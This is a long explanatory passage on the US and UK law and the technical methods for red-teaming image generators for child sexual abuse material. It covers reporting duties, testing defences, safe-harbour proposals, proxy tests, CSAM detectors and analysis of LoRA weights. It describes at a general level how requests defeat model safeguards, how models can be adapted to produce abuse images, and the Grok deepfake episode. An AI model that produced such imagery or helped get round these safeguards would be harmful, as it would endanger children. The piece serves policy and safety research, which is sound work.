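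A provider must report to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after it obtains actual knowledge of an apparent CSAM offence. It does not have to search for such offences. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the limits are $1 million and $850,000 respectively. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) (the REPORT Act) set these limits, which were previously $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones.

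Section 2252A is on the list of offences that a provider must report, but section 1466A is not. A provider therefore seems to have to report a realistic picture of an invented child, since it looks like CSAM to an ordinary viewer, but does not have to report an obscene cartoon. The provider also decides what details to include in the report, which helps explain why Amazon's reports contained so little. A company reporting a test image can choose to make its report more useful, for example by using the Tech Coalition's template for such reports.

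After reporting, the company must preserve the material for one year, which the REPORT Act extended from 90 days. It must store the files securely and limit staff access to what the preservation rules require. The company therefore has to keep an image that an individual relying on the fewer-than-three defence would have to give up. According to Counsel Stack, Section 2258B bars criminal charges and civil claims against the company and its employees arising from these reporting and preservation duties, with exceptions for conduct such as intentional misconduct or actual malice.

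An employee who deletes the image immediately may satisfy the personal defence but leave the employer with nothing to preserve. The deletion may be lawful, because the duty to preserve formally begins when the company submits its report, but it would destroy evidence that could show whether the image was a copy of a real photograph.

The law is also unclear about whether engineers may use the preserved image to improve a filter. A provider may keep reported material for longer than a year to prevent child exploitation or reduce its spread, and a better filter would serve that aim. But the same section lets staff access the material only as needed to comply with that section's requirements, and improving a filter may not qualify.

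#### Running the prompt again

Engineers normally repeat a failed test to confirm the fault, then run it again after the repair. After the first failure, however, the tester knows that the prompt can produce an abuse image. If a later run produces another, a prosecutor could argue that the tester produced it knowingly. If the repaired model refuses, the prosecutor could still call the request an attempt. The tester might answer that someone who hopes for a refusal does not intend to produce anything. This argument is reasonable, but it is unclear from the statutes whether it would succeed.

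A request to a model on another company's servers might amount to soliciting obscene material, which section 2252A also prohibits. Congress added that offence in 2003, before software could generate photorealistic pictures on request, so it is unclear how a court would apply it to a prompt.

Keeping the prompt is safer than keeping the picture, because words are not a visual depiction. There is still some uncertainty, because the definition of "visual depiction" includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and a prompt saved with the exact model and its random starting value can sometimes recreate the same picture. Calling the words themselves an image would be a stretch, but a full technical log comes closer to the definition than the prompt alone.

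### What *Anderegg* protects

On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the government could not prosecute Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, under section 1466A for possessing obscene images of invented children at home. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children, and sent such images to a minor on Instagram. Instagram's parent company, Meta, reported the messages to NCMEC in October 2023. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court upheld that dismissal.

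The judges based their ruling on three Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban home possession of sexual images of real children, because the bans aimed to protect the victims, not to control the viewer's mind. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it held that this reasoning does not cover images made without real children, and struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors.

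Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which is mostly limited to obscene images. Anderegg's case fell between the earlier decisions, because the images were allegedly obscene and in his home, and the government admitted that they showed no actual child. The appeals court concluded that *Stanley* protected his possession of them unless the government had a reason as strong as the one in *Osborne*.

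The government argued that offenders use such images to groom children, that the images normalise abuse, and that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse material. It also argued that realistic fakes make it hard to prove that any picture shows a real child. The appeals court found that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002. The Supreme Court had left open the possibility that a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to child abuse might justify a ban, but the government largely repeated its old arguments. The judges also looked at the research themselves but reached no firm conclusion.

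The government also pointed out that the offence required a connection with interstate commerce. It planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the charge still punished possession at home.

#### Why companies gain little from it

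The judges based the right on the privacy of the home, and it is not clear that an AI company's office or rented server has the same protection. More importantly, the ruling covers only possession, and a company that tests an image generator also produces images. The production charge against Anderegg still stands. A contractor who tests models at home might be able to rely on the ruling if charged with possessing an image, but not if charged with producing it.

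A tester would also find it hard to obtain the government's admission that no real child was involved. If a model had memorised a training photograph, or produced a recognisable child, the images would fall outside the ruling. In 2002 the Supreme Court expressly declined to consider pictures altered to show real children, noting that they affect those children's interests.

*Anderegg* binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a constitutional challenge by a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images. It held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children shown are real or fictional. The ruling does not directly contradict *Anderegg*, because Seaton was charged with receiving the images, not with having them at home. His lawyers asked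 the Supreme Court in March to hear the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* wrote separately that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert also called on the Court to clarify the law. A ruling on home possession would matter a great deal to defendants like Anderegg, but whichever way the Court ruled, it would change little for safety testers unless it also addressed production.

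### The argument for a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who analysed Amazon's reports, wants Congress to protect companies that test their models for CSAM. She argues, as Tech Policy Press reported in September 2025, that offenders can try anything while the people responsible for stopping them have to avoid the most relevant tests. Tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so a weakness that a company misses can have wide effects.

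Preliminary work by Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and her colleagues suggests that a company may still need to test a model after removing dangerous material from its training data. They automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. This supports testing finished models, but not necessarily by generating CSAM, since the researchers found the weakness with a harmless picture.

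Legal uncertainty also discourages work that may be lawful. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Tech Policy Press that the organisation would do more red-teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM. These delays slow development, which depends on many quick cycles of testing and repair.

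#### Prosecutors' promises and civil lawsuits

Pfefferkorn considers several ways to protect testers from prosecution. The Justice Department could make private agreements with individual companies, but this would not work for a whole industry. It could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute careful testers, like its 2022 policy on security research. A president could issue an executive order, but a later president could revoke it, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. She therefore prefers a short, narrow statute.

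The comparison with security research has limits. A researcher who finds a flaw in a computer system usually ends up with a description of the flaw, whereas a successful CSAM test can produce an illegal image, possibly one that resembles a real child. A federal promise not to prosecute would also leave testers exposed to private lawsuits and state prosecution. Section 2252A allows anyone harmed by a violation of it or of section 1466A to sue for compensation and punitive damages, and state prosecutors enforce their own laws. A statute could remove both risks, as section 2258B already does for companies that report and preserve CSAM.

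#### The Grok episode

After users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexual deepfakes in early 2026, Pfefferkorn repeated her proposal in *The New York Times*. She called for immediate congressional hearings and a law to protect testers, according to a summary by Newser. She pointed out that the government had protected security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and warned against another long delay. In an interview for PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, she conceded that the solution was not as easy as her article's headline had suggested.

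Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI had much interest in making its model safer. That doubt seriously weakens Grok as the main example of why a safe harbour is needed, because a safe harbour permits testing without requiring it and so helps only companies that want to test. Much of the problem with Grok also involved adults. A company can test whether its model will undress someone in a photograph by using pictures of consenting adults, which requires no exemption from CSAM law. The case for a safe harbour is stronger where the problem involved children, because the test closest to the actual misuse is illegal.

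#### Proposals in the states

Some states have already acted, including Arkansas, whose law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing. The exception can protect a tester from prosecution under that law, but federal prosecutors can still bring charges under the stricter federal statutes. A company that relied on it would still need federal permission, and possibly permission from other states where it has staff or servers.

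OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends that states cover AI-generated and digitally altered material in their CSAM laws, clarify when an attempt is a crime, and allow a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work. The last two are linked, because making it easier to prosecute a user whose request a model refused also increases the risk for a tester who made the same request to check that the model would refuse. A safe harbour could protect the tester while still allowing the user to be prosecuted. Its exact terms are worth examining, because OpenAI would benefit from the protection and "prevention" could cover much more than testing. As in Arkansas, a state safe harbour cannot exempt anyone from federal law.

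#### Who would qualify

The main objection to immunity is that people who want abuse images could pretend to be safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and people who have a contract with it. That would exclude an anonymous user who claims after an arrest to have been doing research. It would also exclude academics and journalists unless the company agreed to work with them, which would give the company control over who may look for its failures. Britain's scheme lets the government choose instead. Some AI companies promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who follow their rules, but that cannot protect them from criminal charges.

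A contract also does not prevent a legitimate employee from carelessly generating far more images than a test needs or storing them badly. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the REPORT Act, which protects contractors that NCMEC chooses to help with its work on CSAM. These contractors must limit the number of employees with access, encrypt the material and undergo an independent security audit every year. They lose their protection if they act negligently or commit deliberate misconduct. A testing law could use similar conditions and also limit how many images a test may generate. These rules would be expensive for a small laboratory, but they would address much of the concern about careless testers.

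The REPORT Act also suggests that Congress can agree on narrow child-safety laws, since it passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. Protection for testers is politically harder. Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that this is because some people in Congress see it as a favour to large technology companies. Federal law did not protect this kind of testing in September 2025, and Pfefferkorn was still asking Congress for a law early in 2026.

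## Which countries permit authorised testing or research?

Britain has gone further than the United States towards permitting authorised tests. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers create a defence for approved testers, but as of November 2026 nobody could yet rely on it.

British testers need legal protection at least as much as American ones. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the two countries' laws for forensic investigators. British law bans both making and possessing AI-generated CSAM, so a tester working at home could not count on the kind of protection that the US ruling in *Anderegg* gives.

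### How the British scheme would work

Section 111 took effect on 29 June 2026. It started automatically, because section 255 of the Act brought it into force two months after the Act passed. This only made the power available. Three more things have to happen before a tester has a defence:

1. The Secretary of State, a senior government minister, makes regulations that create a defence to one or more listed offences.
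2. The Secretary of State authorises a particular person or organisation to carry out testing.
3. The tester does work that the authorisation and the regulations cover.

Section 111 does not require ministers to make regulations and sets no deadline for doing so. Before making any, they must consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice about matters for which those governments are responsible.

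The regulations may let the Secretary of State attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They may make it a criminal offence to break the conditions, punishable only with a fine. They may also allow fees to be charged to recover the government's costs of running the scheme. If few organisations apply, each will have to pay a larger share of the fixed costs, which a university laboratory might be unable to afford.

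Ministers will need to decide what the regulations do when an authorised tester makes a mistake, such as storing an image on the wrong server. If any breach of a condition removed the defence, the tester could be prosecuted for possessing CSAM. Limiting the penalty to a fine would give careful testers more confidence in the scheme, but it would also let careless ones keep the defence. Ministers will also need to decide what happens to images that a tester still holds when an authorisation ends, since keeping them could immediately become an offence.

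#### Who could apply

The Act does not restrict authorisation to AI developers, charities or companies based in Britain. An academic could in principle obtain authorisation without the agreement of the company whose model they are testing. This is an advantage over Pfefferkorn's American proposal, under which an outsider would need a contract with the company.

The advantage is smaller for models that run only on their developer's servers. Section 111 does not require developers to give authorised testers access, and a developer could still close a tester's account for sending forbidden requests. Independent testers would find it easier to test models that anyone can download.

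#### Work that may fall outside "testing"

The power covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether someone made or adapted technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to create such material. Prohibited material means anything that could give rise to one of the listed offences.

This definition fits red-teaming well, but it fits some other work that needs restricted data poorly. For example, measuring the recall of a CSAM detector requires abuse images, but the detector does not create anything. Searching a training set for abuse images is also hard to describe as testing whether a technology can produce them, although an auditor might argue that the search was connected with a test of the resulting model. Using the images from a failed test to train a better filter is also doubtful. A broad reading of "in connection with" might cover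 it, but a cautious company would want the regulations or its authorisation to mention it expressly.

Authorisation also does not give testers access to reference data. A tester who obtains an abuse image needs to know whether the model invented it or reproduced a photograph of a real child. The Child Abuse Image Database, run by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, holds millions of files from police investigations. The Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes software that checks a traveller's device against this database in about 15 seconds, without showing the officer any images. Section 111 does not provide for a similar check on test outputs. Such a check would be useful, although it would find only images the police already had.

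### The case for the scheme, and its limits

In November 2025 the government widened its proposed defence to cover more offences and the whole of the United Kingdom. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, justified the change on the grounds that testing for more kinds of harm would protect adults as well as children, particularly women and girls. The stated purpose was to strengthen safeguards against criminal misuse of AI and support the development of safer systems.

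The argument is strongest for faults that indirect methods miss. There is also some urgency, because IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. That count depends partly on where and how hard analysts look, so it does not directly measure how many images offenders make. It also does not show how many images better testing would have prevented, because offenders often use models they have modified themselves.

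Testing under section 111 would be voluntary, so a company that did not want to discover a weakness could choose not to apply. Making tests compulsory would require another law. Wiggin, a law firm, describes an amendment to the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, that would let ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers might use such a power to require tests, but companies would struggle to comply fully until the testing defence was in operation.

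Authorised tests would also create new collections of abuse images, which someone could steal or leak, and employees might have to view them to confirm the results. Section 111 does not itself require encryption, a limit on the number of images, or psychological support for staff, but ministers can impose all of these as conditions. Congress instead wrote the safeguards for NCMEC's contractors into the REPORT Act. The British method makes the rules easier to update as models change, but an organisation deciding whether to apply cannot yet estimate what compliance will cost.

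### Which offences the defence could cover

Section 112 lists the offences for which ministers may create a defence. These offences cover several steps in a test, including the written instructions and the resulting pictures. The table shows how some of these steps relate to offences in England and Wales.

| What the tester does | Possible offence | On the section 112 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates a realistic abuse image | Making an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child | Yes |
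| Keeps a cartoon of child abuse | Possessing a prohibited image of a child | Yes |
| Keeps advice on producing abuse images | Possessing a "paedophile manual" | Yes |
| Adapts a model to produce abuse images | Making a child sexual abuse image-generator | Yes |
| Requests or creates a fake intimate image of an adult | Requesting or creating a purported intimate image | Yes |
| Keeps an extreme pornographic image | Possessing extreme pornography | Yes |
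| Builds a tool for undressing people in photographs | Making a purported intimate image generator | No |
| Keeps realistic pornography in which someone pretends to be under 16 | Possessing pornography of sexual activity with a child under 16 | No |
| Keeps a terrorist manual | A terrorism offence | No |

The offence of possessing an abuse manual originally covered advice about abusing children, but not advice about making AI images of abuse. The Act extends it to both, partly because the IWF had found guides on dark-web forums that explained how to generate such images. A red team's record of which requests defeated a model's safeguards could contain much the same advice. A British tester therefore cannot assume that keeping a prompt is safer than keeping the picture it produced, so it is important that the regulations cover prompts and test logs.

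Less obviously, the list also omits tools that create fake intimate images of adults. In October 2026 the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new offences covering these "nudification" tools. With the present list, ministers could therefore protect an authorised tester who checks whether a general-purpose model will create such images, but not one who builds a specialised tool to find out how easily an offender could build one.

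The rules also differ within the United Kingdom. The Scottish list includes sharing intimate images but not creating fake ones, and the Northern Irish list has no specific intimate-image offence. These differences may simply reflect each place's criminal law, but an organisation with staff in London and Edinburgh would still have to check the list that applies in each city.

Ministers can amend the list by regulation, so they could fill a gap without another Act. They could try to add terrorism offences this way. For now, someone who tests whether a chatbot will write a terrorist manual has to rely on the defences in terrorism law.

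### The new offence of having an image-generator

Section 72 of the Act makes it a separate offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", which is something made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

The Home Office aims the offence at people who adapt ordinary image models to make abuse images. They train the models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The IWF found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims. When the Home Office published its factsheet in May 2026, the images from such a model were already illegal, but the model was not.

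Unlike the testing power, section 72 does not come into force automatically. The Secretary of State must set a date for England and Wales, and had not done so by late August 2026. The governments in Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own dates. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* reported that several new pornography offences from the same Act were in force but did not cover section 72, so it is unclear whether the section 72 offence was in force by December.

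#### A general-purpose model or an illegal one?

The Home Office states in a factsheet that the section 72 offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The section's wording mostly supports this, since the possibility of misuse does not mean that a general-purpose image model was made for creating abuse images. But the offence has no exception for developers as such. The factsheet would not bind a court, which would look at what a person made or adapted the model to do.

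Before releasing a model that anyone can download, a careful company might want to know how much further training an offender would need to turn it into a tool for making abuse images. The most direct way to find out is to do that training, but this would produce the kind of model that section 72 prohibits. The adapted model could be illegal even if the company never used it to generate an image.

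The definition covers programs, services and "information in electronic form" as well as complete models, so it plausibly includes the small add-on files people use to specialise a larger model. A prosecutor might even argue that it covers a set of prompts written specifically to produce abuse images, though that would stretch the word "generator". No court had a reason to consider the question before the offence took effect.

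Under the Act, a website that hosts models uploaded by others does not commit the offence if it did not know what a file was and promptly removes it, or disables access to it, after finding out. This matters for platforms such as Hugging Face, which hosts too many models to realistically test each one before publication. The rule gives such platforms an incentive to act on warnings, but not to search for illegal models.

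#### When the company or its managers are liable

If a company commits the section 72 offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. Wiggin describes a change that would make a company criminally liable when a senior manager commits an offence within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Previously, this rule covered only certain economic crimes. Under the change, a company could be prosecuted if its head of safety ordered an unauthorised test, even if the board knew nothing about it.

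The British offence concerns people who make, keep or supply a specialised abuse model. The 2026 paper on the criminal liability of AI providers concluded that in Germany, developers may also be criminally liable for an image that a user generates. Permission to run a safety test would not remove that risk, because a model can pass every test and still produce an abuse image for a determined user.

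### Permission before a test or a defence afterwards

A ministerial authorisation would give a tester much more certainty than the other defences in the Act. The tester would know before starting who had permission, for what work and on what conditions. It would still be a defence rather than complete immunity, so a tester accused of exceeding it might have to argue the point in court. But the argument would be about the authorisation's terms, and a jury would not have to decide from scratch whether the research was worthwhile.

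The older approach in English law is to let a defendant show a "legitimate reason" for having the material. The Act uses it for the new offence of possessing pornography in which someone is, or pretends to be, under 16. Possession carries up to three years in prison, and the defendant has to prove the legitimate reason. The Act does not define the phrase or mention research. A university can help by approving a project and recording why it needs the images, but it cannot decide whether that reason is legitimate in law. A prosecution requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service for England and Wales. That should prevent some unreasonable cases, but a researcher cannot be sure in advance that consent will be refused.

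Section 72 has a different defence for anyone, not only the police, who acts "for the purposes of the prevention, detection or investigation of crime". A safety tester could reasonably argue that finding out how offenders might adapt a model helps to prevent crime, but would again have to prove it after being charged. The defence covers only the image-generator offence, so anyone who ran the model and obtained an abuse image would need a separate defence for the image.

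Researchers who work for Ofcom, the regulator, are in a better position. Section 72 gives a defence to Ofcom's staff, people it engages and anyone who assists it, provided that they act for its online safety functions. A researcher with an Ofcom contract could therefore show in advance why the defence should apply. Until the authorisation scheme opens, a commission from Ofcom could be the clearest route for an outside researcher, but Ofcom would have to want the work done. The intelligence agencies have a similar defence. According to the Home Office factsheet, both follow defences in the Protection of Children Act 1978, the main statute on indecent photographs of children.

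None of these defences applies under another country's criminal law. If an authorised team in London sent a test image to colleagues in California, those colleagues could commit a US federal offence by knowingly receiving it. A British company would not necessarily avoid the image-generator offence by moving the work abroad, because the offence also covers acts by British companies outside the United Kingdom. An international developer would therefore have to keep an authorised test, its staff and its results in Britain, or obtain separate legal protection in every country involved.

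## How can a model be tested for abuse imagery without making any?

According to Kale and colleagues, developers either use proxy tests or avoid testing for CSAM altogether. A proxy test can check which concepts a model combines, which written requests it refuses, which images its filters block, or how further training has changed it internally.

### Combining two harmless concepts

Thiel warned that a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity. Researchers call this concept fusion and study it with harmless pairs of concepts. Kale and colleagues trained models on photographs of blonde people and photographs of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still generate images of blonde people in glasses if the training set contained enough examples.

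Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* to test a defence that child-safety organisations recommend, which is to keep pictures of children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content. Their proxy for CSAM was a child wearing glasses, as in the preliminary work by Redmiles, a team member. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. They trained models on two collections of web pictures, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million, with and without the pictures that a child detector had flagged. Paid raters judged whether the outputs showed a child in glasses.

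The researchers measured difficulty as the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability r, the chance of success within n attempts is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The filtered models needed 12 attempts after training on the smaller collection and 9 after training on the larger one, so at least 22% and 28% of single attempts must have succeeded. An image takes seconds to generate on a suitable chip, so a filter that forces an offender to make a dozen attempts offers little protection. Filtering did raise the children's apparent age, which raters put at an average of about 7.5 years for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. A test that recorded only whether a child appeared would not have shown this difference.

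Creţu and colleagues also considered a filter that misses nothing. They simulated this with an early version of Stable Diffusion and a Pokémon character that did not exist when the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 outputs showed it wearing glasses. The original model would have passed any test for that character, but passing would not have shown what someone could train the model to produce after downloading it.

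A tester can also check each concept separately, without asking the model to combine them. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and then could not get it to draw any. That is strong evidence that users could not prompt it to produce abuse imagery, but few customers would want a model that cannot draw people. If a model can draw both children and nude adults, it has learned the necessary concepts, but the check does not show whether it would combine them or whether a safeguard would stop it.

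Even the adult half of this check carries a legal risk. In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) studied abuse images that users create by accident by generating 400,000 erotic images with six widely used generators, always asking for adults. According to ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre, all six generators produced people whom the study classified as minors, and the share of problematic images reached 36%. Some of those people may have been young-looking adults. Still, a routine test of adult content could easily leave an American tester with more than the two images that the federal possession defence allows.

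### Refusals to written requests

Many image services screen a user's request with a text filter before the generator receives it. A company can test that filter without running the generator, so the test produces no images. Testing this way also reduces the risk of an attempt charge in the United States.

The tester needs to count both the abusive requests that the filter allows and the lawful requests that it blocks. A filter that rejected every mention of a child would score perfectly on the first measure, but it would also block a parent who wanted to design a child's birthday card.

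The result depends heavily on the list of requests. The Tech Coalition advises testers to cover several languages and conversations with several turns, because a fixed list may miss new tactics. It also distinguishes manual testing, in which experts can discover new kinds of attack, from automated testing, which gives broader figures but may overlook an entirely new approach. The failure rate from manual testing is not normally meant to be representative. A company that reports a 99% refusal rate therefore needs to explain who wrote the requests and how.

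Outsiders cannot easily compare such figures without a public benchmark. Even if one existed, Kale and colleagues warn that it might measure a model's general ability instead of its safety. When anyone can download a model, the results of a text-only test may not apply beyond the developer's own service, because other people can run the model without its separate filter.

### Filters on lawful pictures

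To test an image filter, researchers can use lawful pictures that share one feature with CSAM, either the presence of a child or sexual content. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of detecting children. One of their test sets, from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), contains 10,000 web pictures with captions. Annotators found a child in 1,675 of them and no child in 8,262. They disagreed about the other 63, which the researchers left out. The table gives the most sensitive detector of each type on this set.

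| What the detector reads | Child pictures caught | Other pictures wrongly flagged | Share of flagged pictures that show a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The combined detector missed about 100 pictures of children and wrongly flagged about 2,900 pictures without children. After using it to filter their training data, Creţu and colleagues estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger one.

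False alarms matter less when a developer is cleaning training data, as with Amazon's loose threshold, than they would if a company blocked 35% of its customers' harmless outputs. They can still have side effects, though. After filtering, the model trained on the larger collection was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had contained children.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) turned captions from news pictures into requests for sexual, violent and other harmful images, and sent them to five open models. Automated moderation missed a substantial amount of the harmful output. Researchers are allowed to look at such images and correct the filter's mistakes, but most developers of CSAM filters cannot do this with real CSAM.

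A detector that performs well on each feature separately may still perform poorly on the combination. For example, it may have learned to estimate age from faces, but abuse images do not always show a face. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their glasses test covers only pictures with faces, mostly of dressed people.

### Detectors for pictures that developers cannot see

Some researchers avoid the proxy problem by running the detector where the real data is held. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter et al., 2024) uses pictures held by Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline that belongs to the research institute NASK. Only the hotline's staff may look at the illegal pictures. They label each one, and in part of the collection they also mark where people and body parts appear. The researchers may preview the lawful pictures. They run their models on an isolated server and receive aggregated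 results.

This arrangement measures performance on real abuse material, which a proxy cannot do, but some kinds of picture are scarce. One category, sexual activity in the presence of a minor, had fewer than 50 examples. If a detector caught 45 out of 50, its true recall could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. A sample that small could show which of two detectors was better only if they differed greatly.

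The researchers also cannot look at the pictures their detector missed, which is how engineers normally work out what went wrong. The hotline's labels make it possible to count errors by category. Software can add other attributes, such as brightness or the objects shown, and the custodian can release totals without showing anyone a picture. The totals might show, for example, that a detector fails mostly on pictures taken in dark rooms. But they will not show a cause that nobody thought to record, and the software that extracts the attributes makes mistakes too.

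Brazilian researchers have worked on both scoring detectors and describing datasets. Macedo, Costa and dos Santos published *A Benchmark Methodology for Child Pornography Detection* in 2018. Macedo and dos Santos later wrote *Seeing without Looking* (2022) with Laranjeira and Avila, which presents a pipeline for analysing child sexual abuse datasets through automatically extracted attributes.

Three of those four researchers later contributed to *Neglected Risks* (Caetano and colleagues, 2025), on ordinary pictures of children in AI training sets. It reported that models able to answer questions about an image could detect children with up to 99.0% success. Creţu and colleagues think this may be too optimistic, because the test used only child pictures whose captions contained certain words and did not count drawings of children. Their own best result was 93.9%, on a test set without those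 restrictions. The gap suggests that a detector's score can depend heavily on which pictures are used to test it, even when anyone is allowed to look at those pictures.

### Reading a model's internals

The small add-on files that specialise an image model are usually made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Platforms that host these files need to know what each one does, but they still rely heavily on the uploader's description, tags and sample images, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026). *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 add-ons on one large platform and found a detailed training record in only 21%. An uploader can also lie, and the platform cannot lawfully generate abuse images to check what a file does.

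#### Recording the response to noise

*Evaluation without Generation* tests an add-on by running it on random noise. Image generators of this type normally start from noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. The researchers gave the model noise but no written request, let it go through those steps, and recorded activity inside the network. They never converted the result into a picture. For m samples of noise, they calculated:

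Φ = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ) ÷ m

Each H is the model's average internal response to one noise sample. A simple classifier, trained on add-ons with known purposes, then used Φ to classify a new add-on by purpose.

The method is probably much safer legally than generating images, but some legal doubt may remain. The final step can leave temporary data that software could decode into a picture, and that data might count as a visual depiction under US law. The averages the researchers kept could not be decoded this way.

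Authorised bodies gave the researchers access to 18, 34 and 74 add-ons for three different image models, all of which offenders had trained to generate CSAM. The researchers did not handle the abuse images used in that training. They compared these add-ons with about 1,000 harmless and adult ones from CivitAI, a model-sharing platform. The test caught every CSAM add-on. Its highest false-alarm rate was 4.21%, for harmless add-ons to the FLUX.1-dev model. Computing and security constraints limited the researchers to four noise samples on that model, compared with 512 on the other two. They suspect that some of the adult add-ons the test flagged had also been trained on CSAM.

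This is the most direct published evidence that a test can recognise an abuse model without making an image, but the samples are small. A test could catch 18 out of 18 and still miss about 15% of similar add-ons, or catch 74 out of 74 and still miss about 4%. False alarms could also overwhelm a large platform. At a rate of 4.21%, 100,000 harmless uploads would produce 4,210 wrong flags, and reviewers could not check them by generating images.

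The study also shows how a test can appear to work for the wrong reason. A simpler classifier, using the raw numbers in each file, was about as good as the noise test at separating adult add-ons from harmless ones. But it relied partly on the size of the changes to the model, which tended to be larger in the adult files. When the researchers made all the changes the same size, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the noise test did not get worse. AUROC is the probability that a test ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

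#### Reading the file without running it

Africa and colleagues at AISI do not run the model at all. An add-on stores its changes to the model as tables of numbers, and for each table they calculate the direction in which it pushes the model's internal state most strongly. The idea is that this direction depends mostly on what the add-on draws, and much less on the add-on's strength or trigger word.

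To test this, the team trained 957 harmless add-ons, 300 on computer-generated faces of adults, youths or children and the rest on birds, textures and other neutral subjects. The method told the three age groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993. The age detector did not confidently assign any of 627 add-ons about unrelated subjects to an age group. In another experiment, add-ons showed their age group only in response to a special word. There, the AUROC was 0.83 overall but 0.96 for the child group, which matters most.

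These results are impressive, but they concern age rather than abuse. A detector trained this way might flag an add-on for illustrating children's books, and the team never tested it on an add-on that combined children with sexual content. It could still be useful alongside the noise test. On the full set of harmless add-ons, the two methods together reached an AUROC of at least 0.993, compared with 0.976 for the file-reading method alone and 0.986 for the noise test alone.

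Both methods test one add-on at a time. *Evaluation without Generation* explicitly excludes capabilities that appear only when someone combines several add-ons or merges models. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* notes that training an add-on on one subject often changes how the model draws related subjects too, so finding a change does not establish what the uploader wanted the add-on to produce.

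### What the published guidance advises

AISI and Thorn released a joint safety protocol on 17 December 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2026) gives its title as *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, where CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse. Thorn (2025) says the protocol covers a model's whole life, from training to hosting and moderation. According to AISI, it advises developers to make models harder to prompt or adapt for abuse, and suggests that hosting platforms use monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse.

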